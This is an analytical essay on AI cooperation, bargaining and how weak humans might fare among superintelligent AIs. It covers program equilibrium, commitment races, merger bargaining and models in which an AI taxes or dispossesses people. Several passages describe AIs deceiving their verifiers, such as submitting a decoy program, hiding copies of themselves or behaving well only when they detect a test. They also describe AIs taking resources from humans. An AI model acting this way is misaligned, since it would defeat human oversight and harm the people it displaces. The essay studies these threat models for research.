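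Even if MAIM worked, it would be temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff isn't meant to last for decades. It might only postpone superintelligence while states worked out how to verify what others were building.

### What competition does to citizens

A stable peace between states could still be bad for the people living in them if Morgan MacInnes and Allan Dafoe are right that competition can push states to neglect their citizens. According to Schaeffer's notes, they argue that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, and that over time competition selects for institutions that help a society compete. A technology that seems harmless can therefore make people worse off if it gives an advantage to institutions that neglect them.

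Suppose a free state gives its citizens a welfare of 8 and has a strength of 10, while a harsh state gives its citizens a welfare of 3 and has a strength of 9. The free state wins because it is stronger. A new technology then raises the free state's welfare to 9 and its strength to 12, and the harsh state's welfare to 4 and its strength to 14. Each system now gives its citizens more welfare than it did before, but the harsh state wins, so citizens' welfare falls from 8 to 4.

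MacInnes and his co-authors set out the theory in "Anarchy as Architect", an article in International Studies Quarterly (2024). In one of their historical examples, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated the battlefield and the rest of society. Iron was more plentiful, so states could arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. AI soldiers could concentrate power and wealth again.

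Schaeffer couldn't tell whether MacInnes's workshop talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The talk's argument follows from its premises, but it depends on competition being strong enough to put a state at a disadvantage for treating its citizens well. Liam Patell's model challenges this premise by showing that two competing states can maintain their citizens' welfare, so competition need not destroy it. However, two real states might not reach that equilibrium.

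The repeated prisoner's dilemma suggests one reason why the number of states might matter. Suppose each state gets 3 points a round if all treat their citizens well and 1 if all exploit them. If one state exploits its citizens while the others treat theirs well, it gains an extra 2 points from each of the others, but they all exploit their citizens from then on. With two states, decent treatment can last if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as in the original game. With *n* states, the discount factor has to be at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is about 0.67 for three states and 0.9 for ten, because a state that exploits its citizens first has more states to gain from.

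Having more states also makes it more likely that at least one will turn harsh for reasons of its own. If each independently has a 5 per cent chance of turning harsh in a decade, the chance that at least one will is about 10 per cent with two states and 64 per cent with twenty. *Technological change and the international system*, which covers two centuries, finds that states adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated, because they fear attack or coercion. This supports MacInnes's view that rivalry pushes states to change, although the paper measures how quickly states adopt technology, not how they treat their citizens.

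Having more states could also protect welfare, because if one state exploited its people to gain strength, the others could unite against it. They might cut off its trade or defend its neighbours while continuing to treat their own citizens well. This would require them to notice the exploitation in time, agree on how to share the burden of responding, and still be stronger together than the state they opposed.

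## Agreements between agents that can read each other's code

AIs might overcome the commitment problem, which can drive rivals to war, by showing each other the code that makes their decisions. Game theorists have studied this possibility since the 1980s, using games in which players submit computer programs that read each other before acting.

### Recognising a copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once, by programs that can read each other's text. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program cheats, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so this is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium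 in which the players' moves are the programs they submit. Unlike in the repeated game, the players don't need to be patient, because the punishment comes in the same round.

Tennenholtz also extended the folk theorem to such programs. Every player submits the same text, which sets out a part for each player and a punishment for anyone who submits something different. The parts can be unequal. For example, if B's part is to cooperate and A's is to cheat with probability 0.6, A averages 4.2 and B averages 1.2. B has no reason to switch, because it would get at most 1 with any other program.

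Programs that cooperate only when their text matches exactly can fail over trivial differences. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that one extra space would make two such programs cheat each other. Rewording one program as "if the programs differ, cheat, otherwise cooperate" would have the same effect, although the rule sounds the same. If ten companies each wrote a version with different text, all 45 pairs would cheat.

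A looser test is easier to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early online tournament in which some programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. He thinks the winning program contained those words and cheated anyway.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents FairBot, a program that bases its choice on what its opponent will do instead of how its opponent is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and cheats otherwise. As long as its proofs are reliable, no program can exploit it, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate back.

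Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The explanation is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, a system of axioms that can prove the sentence "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" can also prove X itself. This is surprising because anyone who trusts the axioms would accept that sentence for every X, yet the system can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway.

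Let A be the statement that one FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the other does. The argument has four steps:

1. By the design of the programs, a proof of B would make A true, and a proof of A would make B true.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can easily turn it into a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then "A and B" is true. The programs' axioms are strong enough to establish this.
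4. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof of "A and B". Both programs find it and cooperate.

The programs need not share any text. They can be in different programming languages, and in many cases they can even use different axioms.

The outcome depends heavily on what a program does when it finds no proof. Consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will cheat. Two copies of it cheat each other, although its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. A proof that both cheat would make both cheat, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved a previously open problem by working out what happens when this program meets FairBot. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "cheat" everywhere turns each program into the other, so the two must act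 in opposite ways. Nobody can exploit FairBot, so FairBot must be the one that cheats, and it gets 5 while the other program gets 0.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which earns it 3 when it could have earned 5 by cheating. Barasz and his co-authors consider this a fault and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would cheat a program that always cheats. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. Barasz and his co-authors defend this exploitation by comparing unconditional cooperators to a cold virus, which "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse, though hardly anyone feels obliged to help it spread in return. Being able to read each other's code therefore protects agents that can make their cooperation conditional, but may leave other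 agents open to exploitation.

A real program also has to stop searching for a proof at some point. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, extended Löb's theorem to programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed length. Two FairBots of this kind still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

### Cooperation by simulation

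Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find, but anyone who has a copy of the network can run it. The simplest approach is for an agent to run the other agent's program and copy whatever it does. If both agents do this, each program runs the other in an endless loop, and neither agent ever acts.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solved this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. If ε is 5 per cent, each simulated program has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, so the chain has 20 links on average, and fewer than 1 in 100 chains go past 100 links. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so two of these programs always cooperate with each other. A program that always cheats would get 5 when its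 opponent cooperates unconditionally and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.2, well below the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

The chain of simulations works like a repeated game in which each simulation is an earlier round. The program plays tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, and an ε of 5 per cent corresponds to a discount factor of 0.95. Oesterheld's method turns other strategies for repeated games into programs in the same way.

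A simulating program can also cooperate with FairBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers this kind of pairing. If FairBot had a proof that the simulator cooperates, FairBot would cooperate, and the simulator would copy it. This again meets the condition of Löb's theorem, so the proof exists.

With three players the method stops working. Each program now has two others to run, so at an ε of 5 per cent it starts 1.9 simulations on average, and there are about 600 simulations at the tenth level. Running just one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always help. If the simulation shows that opponent cheating, the program can't determine whether the opponent cheated first or was punishing the third player, so it can't identify which player to punish.

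*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) fixes this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how deep the simulations go, and each program passes on a shortened version, so every branch stops. The programs can then sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player more than their punishment payoff. The paper also proves that without a shared list, simulation cannot sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's text matching can. A world of many AIs might therefore need a source of randomness that all of them trust.

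### When agents see only part of the code

Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that get only a clue about their opponent, such as which family of models it belongs to. They proved that transparency achieves nothing if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. Leaving aside random choices of program, the only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players cheat. Testing an AI's behaviour has the same weakness if the AI can tell a test from a real situation, because it can behave well in the test and cheat afterwards.

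They also simulated populations that choose among eight programs, with successful ones spreading as in the hawk-dove game. They measured transparency from 0, where a program gets no information about its opponent, to 1, where it can identify its opponent exactly. In one version, each program cooperates only if it calculates at least an 80 per cent chance that its opponent is one it is designed to cooperate with. At a transparency of 0.47, both players cheat in every equilibrium. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. With a threshold of 50 per cent, cooperation starts at a transparency of 0.14 or below, and with a threshold of 100 per cent, it requires full transparency.

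This is encouraging because the populations avoided mutual cheating above the threshold, even though it was still an equilibrium there. But the sharp threshold depends on the choice of eight programs and on an unproven assumption about how long certain proofs must be. With the opposite assumption, about 96 per cent of populations still reach full cooperation under full transparency, but no single threshold separates cheating from cooperation.

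### When each side prefers a different agreement

The prisoner's dilemma makes cooperation look easier than it is, because both players want the same agreement. Suppose two AIs, A and B, must choose between two plans for a shared power station. One plan is worth 70 to A and 30 to B, and the other is worth 30 to A and 70 to B. Each AI can insist on its favourite plan or give way. If both give way, they toss a coin to choose the plan.

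| Choices | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A insists, B gives way | 70 | 30 |
| A gives way, B insists | 30 | 70 |
| Both give way | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| Both insist | 0 | 0 |

Reading each other's code doesn't settle who should give way. If A's program always insists, B does best to give way and take 30, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Barasz and colleagues wrote that the natural counterparts of FairBot turn other games into bargaining problems but don't provide a way to solve them.

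Transparency can even make matters worse by rewarding whoever commits first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone created their options out of malice. Such an agent gives in to a rival that has already committed, since 30 is better than 0. Its rivals know this, so each agent wants to commit as early as possible, perhaps before reading the other's code or thinking much about the consequences. If both do so, both get nothing. The choice between committing at once and waiting to read the other's code has the same payoffs as the table, so transparency only moves the problem to an earlier stage.

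An agent can discourage such commitments by sometimes refusing them. If B accepts A's favourite plan only 70 per cent of the time, A can expect 0.7 × 70 = 49 from insisting, which is less than the 50 it would get from the coin toss. A then has no reason to insist, so B never has to refuse. This works if A and B agree that the coin toss is fair. If A sincerely believes that it deserves more, perhaps because it runs more copies, it may insist anyway, and both will then get nothing 30 per cent of the time.

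Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a partial remedy called a safe Pareto improvement, which changes the game so that everyone does at least as well as before, however the original game would have gone. For example, the two AIs could agree that if both insist, they will leave the power station unused for a while rather than wreck it, so that each gets 20 instead of 0.

Just making a clash less harmful could leave both sides worse off. In one equilibrium of the original game, each side insists with probability 0.4, so they clash 16 per cent of the time and average 42 each. If a clash gives each side 20 instead, that probability rises to two thirds, they clash 44 per cent of the time, and the average falls to about 37. The same happened in the hawk-dove game when injuries became less severe.

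A safe Pareto improvement prevents this by having both sides instruct their AIs to bargain exactly as if a clash still brought 0. They still clash 16 per cent of the time but average 45.2. Each side would gain by secretly telling its AI to insist more often, so each must be able to check the other's instructions. Even then, the remedy only makes clashes less harmful. Neither side is more likely to get its favourite plan, and a forecaster still can't say which plan they will choose.

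### Merging and the division of 100 units

The most complete agreement would be a merger, in which two AIs build a successor that pursues both sets of goals and then shut themselves down. Neither would then exist to break the deal. They would still have to decide how much weight the successor gives to each set of goals.

The standard theory of bargaining comes from the mathematician John Nash. Suppose A and B can divide 100 units if they agree, and each gets a fallback amount if they don't. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If each agent values every unit equally, each gets its fallback plus half of what remains of the 100 units after both fallbacks are subtracted.

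| A's fallback | B's fallback | Left over | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

The row with fallbacks of 50 and 30 matches the example in the bargaining model of war, where those numbers were what each side expected to get from fighting. Two AIs might therefore merge peacefully and still divide the future according to how well each would have expected to do in a war.

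The table also shows why an AI might want weapons that it never intends to use. Suppose both fallbacks are 30, and A builds a weapon that would reduce A's payoff by 10 and B's by 30 if the talks failed. The fallbacks become 20 and 0, and A's share rises from 50 to 60 without A ever using the weapon. B has the same incentive, so the two could spend heavily on threats before they merged.

Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. It wastes nothing, treats identical parties alike, doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures its benefits, and doesn't change when an option that nobody would have chosen disappears. Some theorists reject the last condition. A rival rule by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. If both fallbacks are 0 and B can use at most 40 units, Nash's rule gives A 60 and B 40, while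 the rival rule gives A about 71 and B about 29. A would prefer the rival rule and B Nash's, so they could end up in a commitment race over which rule to use.

The successor's goal also needs the right formula. If the successor maximised 0.6 times A's units plus 0.4 times B's, it would give A everything, because each unit would add more to the total if it went to A. Maximising 0.6 log *a* + 0.4 log *b*, where *a* and *b* are the two amounts, would give A 60 units and B 40.

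These weights might not stay fixed. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch discusses what happens when the two parties disagree about facts. He and his co-authors proved that if no other design would suit both parties better, their joint agent must increasingly favour whichever of them held more accurate beliefs. Suppose the weights start equal, and A puts the chance that a new technology will work at 80 per cent while B puts it at 20. If it works, A's weight becomes 80 and B's becomes 20, and if it fails, the weights are reversed. With the logarithmic formula, each party expects by its own estimate to receive an average of 68 units, so both prefer this to a fixed 50. After two such predictions, a party that was right both times has 94 per cent of the weight. A merger between equals could therefore end up serving one of them almost exclusively, and nobody could predict which one.

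### Shared norms and cheap bargaining

Critch and Seb Krier, who were both on the programme of the May 2026 workshop in Berkeley, have each written an essay on the subject of their talk. Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* describes a game in which very diverse intelligent beings try to give the same answer to a moral question. They can't communicate, but they all know the question and understand the pressures that shape successful civilisations. A claim is "Schelling good" if they would converge on it. Like the focal points that limit wars, such answers might help strangers choose one agreement among many. One suggested use is in meetings between civilisations.

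A reader objected that the answer depends on how the question is worded. A civilisation that robs outsiders might agree that "stealing is bad" is the natural answer, yet consider the question unnatural. If the question distinguished between stealing from members and stealing from outsiders, the same civilisation might expect everyone to approve of robbing outsiders. This is a serious problem if AIs regard people as outsiders. A norm against theft also doesn't determine who should own what to begin with, which is what A and B disagree about when they divide 100 units.

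Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* applies to AI agents the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people can settle many conflicts by private deals if bargaining is cheap enough. Suppose a bar earns $30 a night from late music, and the noise costs each of its 40 neighbours $1, so stopping the music would create a net gain of $10. If negotiating costs each neighbour $2, the total of $80 exceeds that gain and a deal isn't worthwhile. It would be if AI agents could negotiate for a cent per neighbour. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, similarly hopes that AI agents will negotiate and check agreements for the people they represent.

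The music stops whoever has the legal right, but the neighbours might pay the bar $35 to stop if it has a right to play, and nothing if they have a right to quiet. Easy bargaining makes the efficient result easier to predict, but it doesn't determine who ends up rich. A commenter on Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog also doubted that the deals would be honest. Someone with a more powerful agent could trick the payment system or bribe the enforcer, and AI agents might differ in intelligence far more than people do.

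### Whether real AIs could check each other

Everything so far assumes that an agent can learn what another will do by reading or running its code. Barasz and his co-authors asked whether their results mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". They thought the perfectly reliable exchange of source code was especially artificial. An AI could hand over a cooperative program and run a different one, or keep a second copy of itself on computers nobody else knows about.

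Even honest disclosure might not be enough, because a large neural network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet reliably read its intentions from them. An agent could avoid this problem by running its rival's network, but the rival would have to hand over a complete working copy of itself, which the agent could steal or search for weaknesses. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models in this kind of game, but the players exchange programs written for the game, which are much easier to read than the models themselves.

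Checks don't have to be perfect, though. Suppose an inspection has a probability *q* of revealing that an AI plans to cheat, in which case the other side cheats too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheater can expect 5 − 4*q*, while cooperation brings 3, so cooperation is the better choice if inspections catch more than half of cheats. If successful cheating brought 100 instead of 5, perhaps because it led to permanent dominance, inspections would have to catch about 98 per cent. Verification would therefore have to be most reliable in the cases that matter most for the long run.

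AIs could also avoid inspecting each other's minds by delegating a particular decision to a short program that both can read. Oesterheld's example is a charity that publishes the code it uses to distribute donations. Similarly, two AIs could each give a deposit to a shared program, which would transfer it to the other AI if the depositor cheated. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, cheating on a cooperator yields 5 points instead of 3, so a deposit of more than 2 would make cheating a net loss, provided the program can tell who cheated. If cheating yielded 100 points, the deposit would have to be more than 97, and an AI that owned only 50 could not make a credible promise this way.

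## Weak parties living beside much stronger ones

Bargaining protects each party according to how well it could do without a deal. If one AI could get 98 of 100 units on its own and the other could get nothing, Nash's rule would give them 99 and 1. People living among superintelligent agents might be in the weaker AI's position, with little to offer and no way to retaliate. Yet children live safely with adults, and people go out of their way to protect bees. Several writers have used relationships like these to guess how humans might fare. Each comparison helps only if whatever protects the weaker party would also protect people from AIs.

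### Why an AI might not take everything

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from the jungle, a model by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The strong lose nothing by using force, and the weak cannot form coalitions. If an AI is stronger than every human and always wants more, the only equilibrium is one in which the AI owns everything. An equally strong AI that had no use for more than 60 of the world's 100 units of resources would leave 40 for everyone else.

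His example of an AI that always wants more is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A new one would start with no power and have to invest in gaining it. As long as overpowering the next strongest person takes fewer resources than that person owns, it keeps going until it has everything.

Gans then makes two assumptions that change the result. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and only an AI that specialises in gaining power can gain it. The paperclip AI then has the same problem as the people who built it, because a power-seeking assistant would become stronger than the paperclip AI, take its resources and leave nothing for paperclips. A superintelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch the assistant on. It would still use AIs that only do research, since they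 could not overpower it, and would get its metal by trading. Gans concludes that people would be no worse off because of the paperclip AI.

A superintelligence might be better than people at giving its assistant the right goal. Gans replies that the assistant could never be certain it had gathered enough power, so it would keep gathering more. This reply doesn't apply if an AI can make itself more powerful without changing its goal, because it then needs no assistant and takes everything. Gans doesn't say which kind of AI people are likely to build.

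The argument also depends on betrayal being almost certain. Suppose the paperclip AI can get 10 units of resources by trading, while a loyal assistant would bring it 1,000 and a disloyal one would bring nothing. If it cares only about its expected number of paperclips, it should gamble on the assistant whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1 per cent. People are building increasingly capable AIs without knowing whether they can control them, and an AI might take the same risk.

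### The stationary bandit

A ruler who could take everything may still choose not to. In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson compared bandits who roam with bandits who settle down. A roaming bandit takes all he can find, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit controls one territory and robs the same people every year, so he gains if they have a reason to keep producing. So he takes only a regular share, in effect a tax, and may protect his subjects from other bandits.

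The table shows how this works if people produce 100(1 − *t*) when the ruler takes a share *t* of their output.

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler gets | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler's income is 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is highest when the rate *t* is 50 per cent. So even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects leaves them 25.

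*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies Olson's idea to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and that people can't punish or escape. It could tax people steadily, or it could seize everything at once and leave them producing much less. Suppose seizure brings it 100 in the first year and 5 in every later year, while taxation brings 25 every year. Taxation is then at least as good for the AI if it values next year's income at 79% or more of this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be that patient, since it does not age and can keep backups of itself.

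But this assumes that the AI would earn less after seizing everything than it would from taxes. Suppose its own machines could produce 60 a year from the land, energy and materials that people use. If it collected 25 a year in taxes instead, it would give up 35 a year, so taxation would be the worse choice however patient the AI was. People would lose this protection whenever the machines could produce more than 25 a year.

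A more patient AI would then be worse for people. Suppose replacing them takes a year and requires an investment of 500. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values the extra 35 a year at 315, so it leaves people where they are. A more patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.95, values the same income at 665 and replaces them.

Thompson expects human output to remain valuable because of comparative advantage. A superintelligence might have better uses for its processing power than mining zinc, such as designing spacecraft, and so leave the mining to people. This argument is weak if the AI can easily copy itself, for the same reason that comparative advantage may not protect wages. It also accounts only for the AI's time. Human miners need land for farms and houses, and the AI might have other uses for that land.

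Thompson finds that people have some protection in other situations. If several AIs each controlled a territory, people could move to one that took less. An AI that had only one chance to rob people might still have to pay them, because it could not steal zinc that nobody had mined yet. People could mine only enough for themselves until it paid in advance. If trading with them were worth 10 to the AI and ignoring them 8, it would pay as long as its discount factor over the wait for the zinc was at least 0.8. People do better in this case than under taxation, but only because Thompson's model does not let the AI force them to work.

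All these protections depend on the AI wanting something that people make. Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, though it is unclear what they could offer.

Even where the stationary bandit's logic holds, it gives the weaker party little protection. Thompson points out that it also applies to slavery, since a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education as far as these raised output. The logic gives no reason to look after anyone too old or ill to produce.

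### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Most species that live beside a much stronger one survive without giving up anything in exchange. Biologists would call some of these relationships mutualism, in which both sides benefit. In others, the stronger species avoids or ignores the weaker one. These outcomes are far more common than deliberate extermination, so some people conclude that AIs would probably leave us alone too.

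Bees are the most encouraging example of mutualism, because people could easily destroy them but need them to pollinate crops. People might similarly be useful to an AI that wanted a rare orchid, if hiring collectors were cheaper than building robots. It would help that the AI could explain the job to us. Ants could do useful work for us in narrow pipes, but we have no way to tell them what to do.

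Usefulness protects a species only until something cheaper can do the same work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and only about 3 million in 1960. The animals could work as well as before, but tractors and cars had replaced them. Being useful does not guarantee a good life either. Farmers keep more than 20 billion chickens, many of them in poor conditions.

We mostly avoid jellyfish, because that takes much less effort than exterminating them. Greater power need not change this, since it can make avoidance easier as well as extermination. Suppose exterminating a species takes 1,000 units of effort once, and avoiding it takes 10 units a year. At an annual discount factor of 0.98, avoiding it forever takes the equivalent of 500 units today, so avoidance is better. If new technology cuts the effort for both to a tenth, avoidance still takes half as much.

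The argument is sound but limited, because greater patience again makes the weaker side less safe. At a discount factor of 0.995, avoiding the species forever means a total loss of 2,000, which is more than the loss from exterminating it. The comparison also omits what the stronger side could gain by taking the other's resources. People want very little that jellyfish have, but an AI might want our land and electricity, and the more it could do with them, the more it would gain by taking them.

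Plankton are safe from us because we hardly ever think about them. An AI that spent its time playing Go in a few data centres might affect people just as little. But many rainforest species have died out because people who had nothing against them wanted the land. Indifference protects the weak only while the two sides need different things, and growth can end that quickly. If an AI economy used 1 per cent of the Earth's land and doubled in size every two years, it would need all of it in less than 14 years.

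The number of species we leave alone is a misleading guide to how AIs might treat people, because most of those species live in the sea or in places where nobody wants to farm. People live on land that AIs could use and depend on energy that AIs would also need, so the better comparison is with animals whose habitat we wanted, many of which did badly.

### The English aristocracy

Unlike wild animals, people have legal rights to their land. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud compared humans with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the new entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. As far as Duvenaud understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Kings, who once had absolute power, became figureheads with a small income. Owners can lose influence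 without losing any property, much as workers in Restrepo's model can keep their wages while their share of total income shrinks.

Duvenaud's history is simplified. Some landowners made fortunes from coal under their estates or from streets built on their fields in London, because they owned something the new economy needed. People who own land or shares in AI companies might also do well, and Duvenaud finds it plausible that humans could collect a small rent forever.

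The law that protected the aristocrats' estates also protected the industrialists' factories, so industrialists had good reason to support it. AIs that owned property might support property rights for the same reason, but they could instead support rights that covered only AIs. Industrialists would have found it harder to exclude aristocrats from the law's protection, because aristocrats sat in Parliament and their children could marry into industrial families.

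Duvenaud expects a comfortable period, possibly a long one, with cheap goods and excellent services. The danger comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so often that land, energy or some other basic resource becomes scarce. He imagines 10 to 100 people living in luxury on one acre. The rest of society might come to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support millions of virtual beings that it considered more deserving. People might then lose their property because the public thought it wrong for them to keep it.

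He admits that this is one of the vaguer parts of his account and "definitely not a foregone conclusion". Like the gradual disempowerment that he and Kulveit describe elsewhere, it doesn't require anyone to break the law or start a war.

### Parents and children

Rights and self-interest would matter less if the stronger party cared about the weaker one. Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, has compared people living among superintelligent agents to children living with their parents. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, interviewed by Greenberg, says that parents are aligned with their children and try hard to keep them safe, but their children don't control them.

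The forum post *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have with a superintelligence* argues that a parent is a better model than an oracle or a genie, which might be too willing to carry out malicious or ill-informed requests. It proposes handing some power to trustworthy AIs while people keep control over what matters most and gain more control as civilisation matures.

Evolution explains much of why parents behave this way, since a line of animals that neglects its young dies out. The biologist William Hamilton proposed that selection favours helping a relative if *rb* is greater than *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b is* what the relative gains, and *c* is what the helper loses. A parent and child have an *r* of one half, so selection favours a parent's sacrifice if the child gains more than twice what the parent loses. An AI has no genes in common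 with us, and a line of AIs that neglected people might grow faster than one that didn't.

Adoptive parents show that love does not depend on shared genes once the capacity for it exists. Developers would therefore not have to recreate evolution to build AIs with the same kind of affection, though nobody knows how to build them reliably. In a November 2025 interview, Patel suggested to Sutskever that the human brain is an encouraging example. Its oldest parts make us want status, though they are too simple to understand what brings it in modern society, and its cleverer parts work that out and pursue it. Sutskever agreed that evolution gave us such social desires very reliably, but said that how it did so was a mystery.

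Neighbours, relatives and courts also watch parents, and a court can remove a child from a cruel home. Only other AIs could protect people under a superintelligence in this way. Children become as capable as their parents in about twenty years, and parents give them more control as this happens. People would not catch up with a superintelligence by waiting, so it would have less and less reason to defer to them.

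### Humans working for ants

Even a devoted superintelligence would need to know what to do for us. Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this problem through imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. Conitzer assumes that these humans reliably do what the ants have somehow made them do, and asks whether the ants would be happy with the result.

In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. No ant would think to ask them to study disease, so they never do, and a plague destroys many colonies. In another, the humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside ant hills. Some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants before the humans kill them. The ants could not have forbidden this because they have no idea what a farm is.

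The other memoirs try different limits on what the humans may do.

| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Study anything, but help only with the usual tasks | They identify a deadly fungus but do nothing about it |
| Give information, but not act | They tell ants where to find food, but cannot explain infection |
| Act only in ways that ants can recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use a fungicide |
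| Do anything that leaves ant hills unchanged | They spread through the galaxy to protect ants, who never leave Earth |
| Do what ants would want if they understood everything | A council debates what that is, and sends some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light |

If the ants allow only what they understand, they lose most of the help that humans could give, but if they allow more, they cannot tell whether the humans are helping. The council tries to avoid this by working out what better-informed ants would want. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would no longer be like ants. The memoirs show forecasters that very different worlds would still be possible after the alignment problem was solved.

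Unlike the ants, people can ask questions, which is a great advantage. A patient can sensibly agree to take a fungicide without knowing any chemistry, as long as someone explains what will happen with and without it. The patient can also ask another doctor, as people might ask a rival AI. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that people could eventually understand anything important with enough help. But he sees no grounds for confidence, since quantum physics, after a century of study, still seems to be near the limit of what people can grasp.

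He would also feel safer if there were moral facts that a superintelligence could discover for itself. But we might not like what it discovered. He gives the example of an AI that correctly concludes it should fill the universe with a society of lizards and let humanity die out.

### Becoming part AI

Conitzer leaves out the possibility that people merge with AI, which was Sutskever's answer when Patel asked how AI could go well in the long run. Sutskever began with the short run, when there might be a universal high income. He thought things could go well "for quite some time" if the first several very powerful AIs cared about sentient life, meaning all beings that can feel. He suspected it would be easier to make AIs care about all sentient life than about humans alone, because the AIs would be sentient themselves.

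Patel objected that most sentient beings would then be AIs. If 8 billion people lived among 8 trillion AIs and each counted equally, people would make up 0.1 per cent of those the AIs cared about. Sutskever accepted that this might not be the best aim. He also wanted some limit on the power of the strongest superintelligence but did not know how to impose one.

Since he expects every government to fail eventually, he doesn't think a high income would protect people forever. He objects to personal AIs because their owners would stop taking part, like a landowner who leaves everything to a steward and signs whatever the steward brings. Even a rich landowner would have trouble noticing if the steward became dishonest, and more trouble replacing him.

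That leaves becoming part AI, which he imagines people doing through a much more advanced version of Neuralink's brain implants. He called this "the answer to the equilibrium" but did not explain why he dislikes it.

One objection is that the human part might be too slow. If a person can follow 10 decisions an hour and the AI part makes 10,000, the person either takes part in one decision in a thousand or makes the AI wait. An AI that waits will fall behind rivals with no human part, just as the lineage that enjoyed some leisure fell behind the one that only worked. To prevent this, the implant would have to speed up the person's thinking, but the more it did so, the less of that thinking would happen in the original brain.

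A person with such an implant might also no longer want what they wanted before. Conitzer's point about ants applies here, since someone who could follow everything a superintelligence does would be very different from anyone alive today. The change need not be a loss, since few adults regret no longer wanting what they wanted at age five. But children don't choose which adults they become, and a company that designed the implant could influence what its customers wanted afterwards.

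Finally, some people would refuse the implant. If nine in ten accepted it, the remaining tenth would live beside minds far more capable than their own, and would still need something to protect them. Unlike people living among ordinary AIs, they would have parents, children and friends among the stronger minds. Those ties might protect them for a generation or two, but would weaken as the two groups came to share fewer relatives.

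## Experiments with populations of AI agents

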